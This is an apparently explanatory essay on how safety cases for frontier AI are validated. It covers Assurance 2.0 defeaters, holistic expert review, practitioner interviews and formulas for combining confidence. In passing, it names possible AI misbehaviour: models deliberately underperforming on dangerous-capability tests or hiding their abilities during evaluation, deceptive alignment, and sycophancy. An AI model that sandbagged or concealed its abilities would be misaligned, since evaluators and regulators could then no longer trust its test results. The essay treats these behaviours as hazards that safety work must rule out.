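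Psychologists have tested how well people make such judgments. In a famous experiment, they described Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people judged it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that people were reporting how well the description supports each statement, which is what confirmation measures capture. If so, people may be decent judges of evidence. But a reviewer who gives a number for the *probability* of a claim may then be reporting how well the evidence supports it instead, which is a problem for a method that also uses such probabilities.

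### Hunting for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to the hazards that engineers look for in a system. A reviewer with only a vague doubt can attach it to a step straight away. Someone later investigates the doubt and either dismisses it or sharpens it into a specific defeater with its own argument and evidence. If the defeater does not hold, the developer records why, so later reviewers with the same worry can find the answer.

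Fixed rules determine how an unresolved defeater affects the rest of the case. For example, unless somebody refutes the evidence that a company will not follow its shutdown protocol under pressure, reviewers must mark the shutdown sub-claim "unsupported". The seven-day claim depends on that sub-claim, so it becomes unsupported too, as does every claim above it, up to the top-level claim. Reviewers do not mark these claims "false", because a flaw in the argument for a claim does not show that the claim is wrong. The company might take the model offline in time for some other reason, such as a government order. Reviewers mark a claim false only when somebody has established its exact negation, and even then they mark the claims above it only as unsupported.

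These rules leave little room for persuasion. Under Assurance 2.0, good evidence elsewhere in a case cannot make up for an unanswered defeater, whereas a committee that discusses the case in general terms can note a concern and move on because the rest of the case is impressive.

All this depends on somebody finding the defeaters, and the people who write a safety case have reasons not to look hard. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the explicit goal of finding flaws, first within the team, then elsewhere in the company, and then outside it. They compare this to opposing lawyers, whose biases roughly cancel out. They also cite an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved partly credited the reviewers' mindset, since they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. Counting defeaters is a poor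 way to judge how well people searched, because they can pad the list with trivial ones. Bloomfield and Rushby would judge the search as engineers judge a hazard analysis, by the method's track record and how carefully people applied it.

### Residual doubts and indefeasible confidence

Some doubts will remain, and a developer who accepts one must show that its risk is below a threshold for concern. This risk combines the likelihood of being wrong about the doubt with the worst consequences of being wrong. Small doubts can also add up. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if an automated code checker leaves questions for humans to settle, ten might be acceptable but not a hundred.

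A safety case is finished when it gives "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that reviewers have considered the doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that would change the decision. This does not require certainty. A case can meet the standard with ten known doubts if people have examined each one and consciously accepted it. It fails if nobody looked for doubts, even if none are listed.

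This may be out of reach for frontier AI. Barrett and colleagues found a problem when they applied the method to the seven-day example. If the developer wants to accept, as a residual doubt, that monitoring may not catch every novel attack within a day, someone must estimate the harm from the attacks it misses. But the developer relied on monitoring because nobody can foresee those attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, but they do not develop the idea.

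Some premises are known to be slightly false, such as simplifying assumptions in a model. *Understanding* (2026) relates Assurance 2.0 to the work of the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls such premises "felicitous falsehoods" when they are useful. The paper argues that side-claims and assessments of confidence can justify them, but concedes that the method should represent them more explicitly. This concession is significant because reviewers can mark a claim as true, unsupported or false, but not as "false but close enough", which describes much of what people know about complex systems.

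### Risk limits and proofs

Some researchers want AI developers to meet a numerical limit on risk, as nuclear plants do. According to *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, an essay on the science of AI safety, designers of new reactors in the United States must show that the theoretical frequency of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers list the events that could start an accident and follow each one through the success or failure of every safety system. In a hypothetical case where a coolant pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that sequence adds 1 in 100,000 a year to the total. The regulator's guidance also covers which techniques and approximations are acceptable, and how to document them.

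Such a limit is attractive because a company cannot reinterpret it later, as it could a promise of "acceptable" risk. The figure is part of the claim about how often reactors fail, and a reviewer may be more or less confident in the argument for that claim. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that anyone who needs a number put it in the claim and argue for it there. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a new method for a different task, which is combining confidence in the separate steps into a figure for the whole case.

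Tests alone cannot establish very low failure rates. Airliners need critical systems that fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Regulators can approve aircraft because the design and its analysis also give engineers reason to believe that the software has few or no critical faults. Testing then adds to that confidence.

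*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious standard. Developers would write a model of the world in which the AI acts and a formal specification of what counts as safe. A verifier would then establish that the AI's behaviour meets the specification in that model. If this worked, reviewers could check a proof instead of relying on a developer's account of its tests. The proof would also cover every situation in the model, including those no tester had thought to try. The British research agency ARIA has a related programme called Safeguarded AI.

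Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, consider the proposal an exception to the weak methods they see elsewhere in AI, but incomplete. They divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps and find only three in the proposal: describing the environment, writing safety requirements, and verifying that the system meets them. It omits the search for hazards, the check that the requirements deal with those hazards, and the overall safety case, which they consider the most difficult and failure-prone parts. They say that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification, and that the failures have been in the requirements. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor before the crashes, and proving that the software met its specification would not have prevented them.

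A similar problem affects the world model. Although the proof is closed in Oreskes and colleagues' sense, the world model is as open as any model of an aquifer. Verification may also be much harder for AI than for aircraft, because engineers know how flight software works and nobody understands a large trained model in comparable detail.

### The missing science

The main objection to risk limits and proofs is that AI lacks the science they need. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* favours the nuclear comparison, but likens today's position to estimating a reactor's risk without understanding nuclear physics. It concludes that nobody can yet make a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI systems with correspondingly high risks. Bloomfield and Rushby think current evaluations deliver "very low confidence". AI has no accepted theory that connects a test score to a claim about behaviour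 in use, as the theory of young men's driving would connect Tim's record to his safety. They also suggest that it may be infeasible to find reasons to trust a machine learning system once it is built, because it lacks the kind of design that would supply them.

The essay replies that researchers can use a future safety case to guide what they need to find out. It compares this to Claude Shannon's information theory, which grew partly out of a wartime need for secure communication. An unsupported side-claim can likewise serve as a research question about the conditions under which failure on these tasks shows that a model cannot do the real task. A developer who writes the question down at least tells outsiders what the case lacks.

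This reply is more convincing for research than for decisions about release. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, a case with an unsupported side-claim has not established its conclusion, even if its authors openly admit the gap. A developer who wants to release the model anyway will be tempted to relabel the gap as a residual doubt. The rules forbid this if the risk is significant, but someone still has to judge how significant the risk is.

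Bloomfield and Rushby advise making less depend on the AI model. They give the example of the fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like an atomic bomb. Engineers could try to calculate a very low probability for this, but a better argument is that the core does not contain enough fissile material. For AI, they suggest adding guards, which are simple programs that engineers understand well and that check what the AI does while it is running. Guards suit tasks where checking a result is easier than producing it. They help less with a general-purpose model, because the people who write the guards do not know everything that users will do with the model.

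## The case for holistic expert judgement

Before anyone can write guards for an AI model, or a safety case for it, somebody has to decide which of its possible uses matter, and no rule of logic settles that. People who favour holistic judgement think most of the important questions about a safety case are like this, so they want informed people to weigh the case as a whole. They don't reject structure or formal tests, and the safety engineers among them often draw their arguments as diagrams. But they deny that a case is good enough just because every step has passed a check.

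### What the form of an argument leaves out

Most safety arguments include an inference like this: the engineers searched adequately for hazards and dealt with every hazard they found, so they have dealt with every hazard. The conclusion may be false, because the search may have missed one. The engineers could make the argument deductive by changing the first premise to "we have found every hazard", but Graydon points out in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that this only moves the uncertain step. To judge the new premise, a reviewer must know how similar systems have failed and what people are likely to do with this one. Bloomfield and Rushby would reply that everyone can now see where the doubt is. A holistic reviewer can agree, and add that the hard part, judging the premise, still has to be done.

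Whether a safety case is fit for purpose also depends on the deployment it supports, as well as on its form. Suppose a developer presents the same evidence and the same argument first for a trial with a hundred vetted researchers and then for a public release. A reasonable reviewer might accept the case for the trial but reject it for the release, where a mistake would harm far more people.

Graydon also doubts that the benefits of formal logic outweigh its drawbacks. A safety case has many readers, including engineers who later modify the system, operators who change its procedures and officials who certify it. They all need to understand the designers' assumptions, but many can't read formal logic. Graydon searched four digital libraries for proposals to formalise safety arguments or similar arguments, and selected 20 papers. Few explicitly claimed a benefit, and none supported such a claim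 with substantial evidence. His survey predates Assurance 2.0, which avoids part of the readability problem by keeping claims in ordinary language.

### Evidence that works only in combination

The philosopher Susan Haack makes a related argument about courts in *Proving Causation* (2008). She discusses the case of Mary Oxendine, who was born with a shortened forearm and three fused fingers on one hand. Her parents sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug her mother had taken for morning sickness. Their expert witness had results from animals and cell cultures, and a reanalysed survey of mothers that showed a 30% higher risk. He admitted that no single study showed that the drug causes birth defects, but said that together they did. The jury awarded $750,000. The trial judge overrode the verdict because no conclusion followed from any one study. An appeal court reinstated it and compared the studies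 to the pieces of a mosaic.

Haack defends the appeal court's reasoning, arguing that under certain conditions a body of evidence supports a conclusion more strongly than any of its parts does alone. A court that screens evidence one item at a time may therefore reject the best-supported conclusion. Reviewers could make the same mistake with a safety case if they rejected every item of evidence that didn't establish a claim by itself.

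The Oxendines eventually lost in 1996, after the trial court considered evidence including 14 newer studies of mothers and two analyses that pooled such studies. The court was weighing a different body of evidence by then, so the result does not refute Haack, but it does show that a mosaic can convince people of something that later evidence does not support. In a similar lawsuit, General Electric warned against assuming that enough weak evidence adds up to strong evidence. Whether it does depends partly on whether the pieces could all be wrong for the same reason.

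*Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism*, a NASA memorandum (Chen, 2025), gives an engineering example of that problem. Suppose an aircraft has three computers that back each other up, and each fails on one flight in 1,000. All three fail together on one flight in a billion if the failures are independent, but on one flight in 1,000 if they all come from a bug in a shared operating system. An engineer who tested each computer separately would get the same results in both cases.

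Regulators sometimes ask for different software on each computer. Chen notes that this remedy has a hidden drawback, because each new component interacts with everything else in the aircraft and may fail in new ways, so somebody has to reassess the whole system. AI evaluations can share a weakness too, for example if they all depend on the model not knowing it is being tested. An Assurance 2.0 safety case can include this concern as a defeater or a side-claim about independence, but a reviewer who looks at one test at a time is unlikely to think of it.

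### Safety claims as fallible knowledge

Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, argue that calling a system safe enough is a claim to *know* that it meets its safety requirements. The value judgement about how safe is safe enough is made earlier, when people set those requirements. On their account, a person knows that a system is safe if the belief is true and the person reached it by a reliable process, such as reading and understanding the test results. This knowledge is fallible, because someone can have good reasons for a belief and still be wrong. They argue that certainty is impossible for AI, because nobody can fully interpret the models and developers use copies of the same system in very different settings. For example, a system trained on patients in a London hospital might misjudge patients in Tokyo.

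If a safety claim is fallible knowledge, the people who have the knowledge must convey it, with its limits, to the people who will act on it. Kaas and Habli turn to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in a conversation normally cooperate towards a shared purpose. He described this cooperation in four groups of maxims, which make these demands on the authors of a safety case:

- Quantity: give readers as much information as they need for their decision, and no more.
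- Quality: state nothing that you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant, which depends on what the particular reader knows and has to decide.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Their example is an AI system that predicts when a patient in intensive care can come off a ventilator. A clinician asks which features of the patient it uses, and the developer names the main ones, such as the level of sedation. A regulator asks why ethnicity, gender and age are among the inputs. The developer replies that they were in the training data and have almost no influence on the predictions. The regulator then asks whether a version without them would behave differently, and the developer admits that nobody has trained one. The regulator has found a gap that a polished document could easily have left out.

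This account works best when the safety case's author is honest. Kaas and Habli assume that the safety claim is true, and they judge an exchange by how efficiently it persuades the listener. A developer with something to hide could cite the maxim of quantity as a reason to leave it out. In their own example, they suggest that the developer could have told the clinician that the system does not use age, gender or ethnicity, yet the regulator is told that all three are inputs. The two would then believe different things about the system, and only someone who compared the conversations would notice. So reviewers should ask what a developer has told other people about the same system.

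### Which doubts count

Chen's memorandum, written during a NASA internship, is mainly about a puzzle over what people can know. John researches a car thoroughly, looks up its crash-test results, buys it and says he knows it is safe. Jeanine, an engineer who designed part of its safety system, says that John doesn't know this, and that she doesn't either, because she understands only her own part. Chen argues that both can be right because the meaning of "know" depends on who is speaking. Similarly, a highway is "flat" by the standards of roads but not by those of a laboratory instrument. To know that a car is safe, a person has to rule out the relevant ways it might be unsafe, and more of them are relevant for an engineer than for a customer.

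John and Jeanine may still disagree about which standard is appropriate. The higher one seems better when lives are at stake, but Chen observes that the extra certainty can cost more than the small reduction in risk is worth. She sees safety regulation as a formal way for regulators and companies to agree on a common standard. It also lets customers rely on work they could not do themselves, but it gives them false confidence if they don't have a roughly accurate idea of what the rules cover.

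Aviation has had decades to work out which possibilities engineers must rule out, but frontier AI has no settled list. One reviewer might think a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills, while another finds the idea far-fetched. They could agree on every score on that test and still reach opposite verdicts. More results of the same kind won't settle whether the possibility is relevant, so the reviewers need to discuss it.

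### Judging the whole system

Habli and colleagues at the University of York, which has a long tradition of work on safety cases, want AI developers to start from the system in use. Their proposal, the BIG argument, is balanced because it weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness, integrated because it connects the technical claims with the social and ethical ones, and grounded because it builds on established safety engineering. The top level is an ethical argument about who benefits from a system and who bears its risks. The levels below cover the wider system and then the AI model inside it. A reviewer should be able to trace a possible harm down to the choice of training data.

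One of their examples is an AI system that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis. Sudden changes in the dose of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, can cause serious harm. The original system recommended a large change in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made one in only 3% of the same cases. The developers then added a penalty for large changes to the training objective, gave the model data on how much the dose was changing, and retrained it, which reduced the figure to 8%. The original objective left this hazard out, so a reviewer who checked only whether the model met that objective would have missed the problem. Recognising it required knowledge of how sudden dose changes affect patients.

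In another example, a hospital's procedure requires nurses to have a written prescription before they give a drug. In emergencies, nurses sometimes act on a doctor's spoken order and get the prescription later. An AI system that insisted on an electronic prescription first would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment. Reviewers would learn this from the nurses, but probably not from the safety case.

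These examples concern systems that do one job in a known setting. Habli and colleagues offer less on general-purpose models, for which they mostly adapt an existing template. They accept that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any setting, and they call for case studies of real systems.

Feakins and colleagues apply the York approach to frontier AI. They object that AI safety cases come too late, and they oppose writing separate cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They want developers to identify hazards first, eliminate those they can and reduce the risk from the rest. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Under the British principle they recommend, a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.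 They think this principle helps with existential catastrophe, where the harm seems infinite and even a negligible probability appears to outweigh everything else. But if the harm is infinite, no cost of reducing the risk would be disproportionate, so the principle sets no point at which a company could stop.

The top-level claim of the worked safety case is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The case covers two of many possible dangers: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, the argument has separate parts for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence from published research.

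Feakins and colleagues give an accompanying example about weapons. The training data contain dangerous information that developers cannot completely remove, so they use human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Because this works imperfectly, they also train it to reason about safety rules before answering. The risk owner may then accept that training on human feedback makes the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

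This example covers much more of a model's life than a test at release does, but it is only an outline. The owner accepts the risk of sycophancy, a side effect of the training, but the example leaves out the important question of how often dangerous requests would still succeed. A reviewer who checked each step against the original hazard would probably catch this omission, so even a holistic case benefits from a step-by-step check.

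### How such a validation runs

Holistic reviewers can follow a procedure. Yuan and Kelly describe an approach in which the people with a stake in a system first agree on its safety goals. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), the standard for the diagrams that the York researchers use, includes a review process. For the claim that a developer can shut a model down within seven days of a novel attack, a validation might go like this:

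1. The reviewers, the developer and whoever will decide on release agree on what the case is for and how good it must be. Seven days might be acceptable for a model that a few vetted firms use, and far too long for one that millions of people use.
2. The reviewers question the authors. They ask who can order a shutdown, whether that person has ever done so, and what would happen if it cost the company its largest customer.
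3. They compare the answers with outside knowledge. Security teams can say how long real attacks went unnoticed, and people who have withdrawn other products can say how long that took.
4. The developer revises the case or the system, for instance by giving the power to shut the model down to someone outside the product team.
5. The reviewers record their verdict and their reasons, including who disagreed and why.
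6. They return to the verdict when something relevant changes, such as the model getting new tools or a shutdown drill taking longer than expected.

Formal tests can be used at any point. For example, a logic check before the second step would give the reviewers a list of missing side-claims to ask about.

### What practitioners do

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) invited 29 people from their professional networks and interviewed 19, all of whom had worked on assurance cases for real systems. The 19 had worked in assurance for an average of 16 years, most commonly on cars and defence systems, and 13 were in North America. One interviewer asked everyone the same questions and followed up on their answers. Two analysts then labelled each passage of the transcripts by topic.

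All 19 participants had used review by peers or independent reviewers, twelve had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists. Only five described reviewers checking at each step whether the premises supported the conclusion. One participant thought the industry relied on peer review too much. Another said that looking for defeaters had exposed about 25 problems that a product's earlier safety cases had missed, and that about 12 were hard to fix. Defeaters are also central to Assurance 2.0, so their popularity supports that approach as well as holistic judgement.

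Thirteen participants had a negative opinion of methods that calculate confidence as a number, and one had a positive opinion. Only two had used such a method on a real system. The critics doubted that the results were trustworthy and did not know how they would defend a figure such as 86% to a regulator. Some said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people who trust numbers elsewhere in engineering would trust this one too. The one supporter, who had also reported the 25 problems, found that experts give more useful answers when they have a provisional figure to react to.

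Fourteen participants had used the results of confidence assessments to communicate with managers and others with an interest in the system. Only six had used them to support a decision to deploy it. This fits the idea that a safety case is for shared understanding, but the study therefore provides less evidence about release decisions, which matter most for frontier AI.

Interviews with 19 people can show that certain practices and worries exist and why experienced people have them, but not how common they are. Of the 19 people Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 12 use defeaters. Even if the sample had been random, that result would be compatible with about 38% to 84% of the profession using them (a 95% confidence interval). The sample was not random, and Diemert has published on a method built around defeaters, so his network may contain unusually many people who use them. The study also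 recorded what people do and think, not whether their practices work. For example, all the interviewees use peer review, but the study did not count the errors that reviewers missed.

### Can anyone audit a judgement?

Critics say nobody can repeat or audit a holistic judgement. Another panel might reach a different verdict on the same case, and a later reader might not be able to tell what decided it. Nine of the 19 practitioners in a study by Diemert and colleagues shared the worry that confidence assessments are subjective, though they meant numerical ones too.

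Defenders of holistic judgement reply that reviewers can write down their reasons, which other people can then challenge. In the Oxendine case, for example, the trial judge had explained why he rejected the jury's verdict, so the appeal court could identify the mistake in his reasoning. Outsiders with access to an AI developer's reasons can challenge them too, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) did.

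This reply is fairly convincing about auditing, if the record is accurate and complete enough. Reviewers may write down respectable-sounding reasons instead of the ones that persuaded them. They may also leave out possibilities they never took seriously. If Chen is right that knowledge depends on ruling out the relevant possibilities, reviewers should list both the ones they ruled out and the ones they dismissed as irrelevant. An auditor should start with the second list, since nobody has tested the possibilities on it.

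Written reasons do less to make verdicts repeatable, because two panels can each explain themselves well and still disagree, but the rate of disagreement can be measured. When the two analysts in the interview study labelled the transcripts independently, their detailed labels agreed 57% of the time on average. After they discussed their differences, agreement rose to 97%. The higher figure is weak evidence that the labels are reliable, because by then each analyst had heard the other's arguments. Members of a review panel could write down their verdicts before they meet, so that readers can see how much of the final agreement came from the discussion.

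## Whether confidence in a whole case can be calculated

If the members of a review panel gave probabilities instead of verdicts, someone could try to combine them into one figure for the whole case. A regulator might use that figure to judge how far to rely on the top-level claim, and the developer might use it to judge when the case needs no more work.

### Risk in the claim, confidence in the claim

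A claim may contain a probability, as the limit on core damage in nuclear reactors does, and a reader also has some degree of confidence that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sun are right 19 times out of 20, a listener can be 95% confident in her next one. If she instead predicts a 70% chance of sun, the listener can still ask how reliable her 70% forecasts are.

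A developer can increase readers' confidence in a claim by making the claim weaker. For example, readers will have little confidence in the claim that a model poses no cyber risk at all, because it is hard to support. They may have more confidence in the claim that the chance of damage above a stated amount is no more than 1%.

Confidence matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives only the risk *if its argument is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The overall risk is then:

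P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a developer argues that a model's risk of causing a catastrophe is one in a million. A reviewer is 99% confident that the argument is sound, and thinks the risk would be 1% if it is not. For her, the risk is:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The reviewer's total is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the developer lowered the claimed risk to one in a billion, the total would fall by only about 1%, whereas halving the chance of a mistake in the argument would cut it almost in half.

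A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff have good reason to be careful, yet they give the wrong dose in about 1–2% of drug administrations. An argument can fail in its background theory, in how somebody applied the theory to the case, or in its arithmetic. For AI, the theory is probably the weakest of the three, because there is no accepted account of how test scores relate to behaviour in use.

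Allowing for a possible flaw in the argument hardly changes a claimed risk of 10%, but it can greatly increase a claimed risk of one in a million. A flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than claimed, but a risk of one in a million can be only slightly lower, whereas it could be far higher.

The term that is difficult to estimate is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so this risk may still be small, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. If the reviewer had put it at 0.1%, her estimate of the total risk would have been about one in 90,000, and at 10% it would have been one in 1,000. The formula is a good reason to distrust a very small risk estimate, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

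### The product and the sum of doubts

Ord and colleagues mostly treat an argument as a single unit, either sound or flawed. Assurance 2.0 divides it into steps, and Bloomfield and Rushby originally offered two rules for combining confidence in the steps.

Both rules start from a logically valid step. If the premises (the sub-claims and the side-claim) guarantee the claim above them, then the claim is at least as probable as all the premises being true together. If the premises are independent, the probability that they are all true is the product of their separate probabilities:

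P(claim) ≥ P(premise 1) × P(premise 2) × … × P(premise n)

The second rule does not need independence. Call 1 minus the probability of a premise the doubt about it. The premises fail to establish the claim only if at least one of them is false, and the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities. (Adding them counts some possibilities twice if two of the events can happen together.) So:

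P(claim) ≥ 1 − (doubt 1 + doubt 2 + … + doubt n)

With 0.9 confidence in each of two premises, multiplying the confidences gives 0.81, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives 0.80. The product is the exact probability that all the premises are true if they are independent. The subtraction is exact if no two premises can be false at once. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that it is exact when the doubts are independent.

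Barrett and colleagues apply both rules to the example of shutdown within seven days, with values they made up for illustration:

| Sub-claim | Probability given the evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The seventh component, the side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay, has a confidence of 0.8. The product of all seven is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2. The seven doubts add up to 1.5. Subtracting this from 1 gives −0.5, and a probability cannot be negative, so the sum of doubts gives 0.

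These results are lower limits on confidence, so they do not mean that the company will probably miss its deadline. A lower limit of 0 is consistent with any level of confidence. The company could take two days to detect an attack, three to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down, and so meet the seven-day limit even though the detection sub-claim is false. Barrett and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the claim is true *only* if every premise is, and so treat the lower limits as the confidence itself.

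Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence in the seven-day claim and is equally confident in all seven components. Each component then needs a probability of at least 0.95^(1/7) under the product rule, or a doubt of at most 0.05/7 under the sum of doubts. Either way, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each component. At that level, someone who judged a thousand questions such as whether these executives would switch off a profitable product could be wrong about only seven of them.

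Real cases are much bigger. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) lists six published cases that average 110 items of evidence. If a reviewer were 99% confident in each of 110 independent items, multiplying those confidences would give 33%. She would need about 99.95% confidence in each item to reach 95%, even without counting any side-claims.

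Worse, both rules give higher scores to arguments that omit necessary premises. The seven-day argument needs a further side-claim, that the revision team will reach the right conclusion. If the author adds it with a confidence of 0.9, the product drops from 0.17 to 0.16, although the argument is now better. This happens because the calculation in effect treats a missing premise as certain. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the results by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues call such adjustments ad hoc and subjective.

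The numbers are more useful for comparisons. Barrett and colleagues ask which of two defeaters to investigate first. They suppose that answering the doubt about undetected attacks would raise the first figure in the table from 0.6 to 0.85, while answering the doubt about commercial pressure would raise the figure for shutdown from 0.8 to 0.9. The product would be 0.25 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, so the developer would gain more by dealing with detection. Both products include the same five other values, so a team could get all five badly wrong and still rank the two defeaters correctly, provided its guesses about the improvements are roughly right.

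### Separate lines of argument

A second line of argument for the same claim can raise the total, whereas every extra premise so far has lowered it. Suppose two independent lines of argument, which engineers call legs, each establish a claim with probability 0.9. The probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so confidence in the claim is 0.99. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation the product of doubts.

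In practice, legs often depend on the same assumption. One leg might be that a model failed a set of hacking tasks, and another that novices who used the model did no better than novices without it. Both assume that the model was not hiding its abilities. If that assumption has a probability of 0.95, and each leg has a probability of 0.9 if it holds, the combined probability is 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94. A third leg with the same assumption would raise this to just under 0.95, and more legs could never raise it above 0.95. At that point the developer should work on the assumption instead.

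Adding a second argument also changes the result of Ord and colleagues' formula. Suppose the developer in the one-in-a-million example adds an independent argument that is also 99% likely to be sound. The chance that both arguments fail would be 0.01%, and the overall risk would drop from one in 10,000 to about two in a million. But if half of each argument's 1% chance of failure comes from a shared assumption, the overall risk is still about one in 20,000.

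Reviewers need to ask what happens if the legs turn out not to be independent. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which testing makes an engineer 95% confident that some software has no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code makes her 90% confident. Multiplying her doubts (0.05 × 0.10) leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. They then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, and get 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, but a second piece of good evidence should not reduce confidence. The calculation gives the engineer no confidence if the methods are not independent, but she would still have her test results. If she falls back on 95% in that case, she gets 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%. Multiplying is right for an assumption without which neither leg works, such as the one about hidden abilities.

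### The NASA study

People had proposed many other ways to calculate confidence before anyone applied them to AI. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five of the twelve used Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams with arrows showing which probabilities depend on which others. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or one of its relatives, which distinguish believing a claim is false from not knowing whether it is true. The last used weighted averages.

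Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each technique's published example and then changed the example to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example that was not suitable for changing.

Six of the techniques let good evidence hide bad evidence. In one test, Graydon and Holloway took an argument covering 21 hazards and replaced good evidence about one of them with very poor evidence. The overall score for the safety claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, which still counted as acceptable. When they then relabelled 19 of the well-handled hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08. A developer could therefore pass or fail depending on how finely someone had divided the list of hazards.

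Another test lowered the confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%. The calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%, although nobody should trust a system whose hazard list is almost certainly incomplete. A third technique used a questionnaire about who had compiled the hazard list and who had checked it. Two engineers known to be incompetent could get the highest score if they worked independently and had attended the workshops.

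Evidence for the techniques was weak. For one, the developers had compared its results with the judgements of 31 master's students, but they had used the same students' answers to set its parameters. For another, the developers had given 21 safety experts a presentation and then surveyed them, and 13 agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate. The survey recorded only what the experts expected, and some may have wanted to please the researchers.

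Graydon and Holloway concluded that using any of these techniques to decide whether to deploy a critical system is unjustified until research gives strong, direct evidence that its results are trustworthy. They did not show how often the techniques go wrong, and a defender could object that they picked unusual cases, but they place the burden of proof on the people proposing a technique. They suggest testing whether different assessors get similar results for the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system get similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Passing the first test is not enough, because a technique that always reports "medium confidence" would pass it.

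### A reply and a new method

Bloomfield and Rushby replied in December 2025 that these counterexamples do not affect Assurance 2.0, because reviewers calculate confidence only after judging the argument logically sound. By then, they would have rejected a case with very poor evidence about one hazard. This is a good defence of the whole procedure, but the earlier review catches the problem, so the reply gives no reason to trust the number calculated afterwards.

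They also no longer recommend their earlier rules, the product and the sum of doubts, for general use. They now think these rules always give very low confidence in the top-level claim and take little account of the argument's content. In the new method, the assessor chooses a formula based on how the sub-claims are related. The table applies the options to three sub-claims with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

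| How the sub-claims relate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so assume the worst | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, and independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of conditional probabilities (0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Average, weighted by importance (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.87 |
| One covers everything the others do | Highest value | 0.90 |
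| Each supports the whole claim independently | Product of doubts | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3% depending on the formula, so the choice of formula can matter far more than the accuracy of the inputs. The assessor chooses the formula by judgement. A developer who wants a high score has a reason to describe similar tests as independent, though a reviewer can see that description and challenge it.

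The weighted average can overstate confidence in a whole case. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate it with a system that faces one hazard, another hazard, or some other case such as both together. These account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence that the system can cope with them is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, so the average is 90.5%. This is a sensible estimate of the probability that the system will cope on one occasion when exactly one of the three cases arises. But a safety case usually claims that the system can cope with *all* of them, and the probability of that cannot be higher than 80%, the lowest of the three figures. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend the average for the components of a larger system, but the same problem arises if every component has to work.

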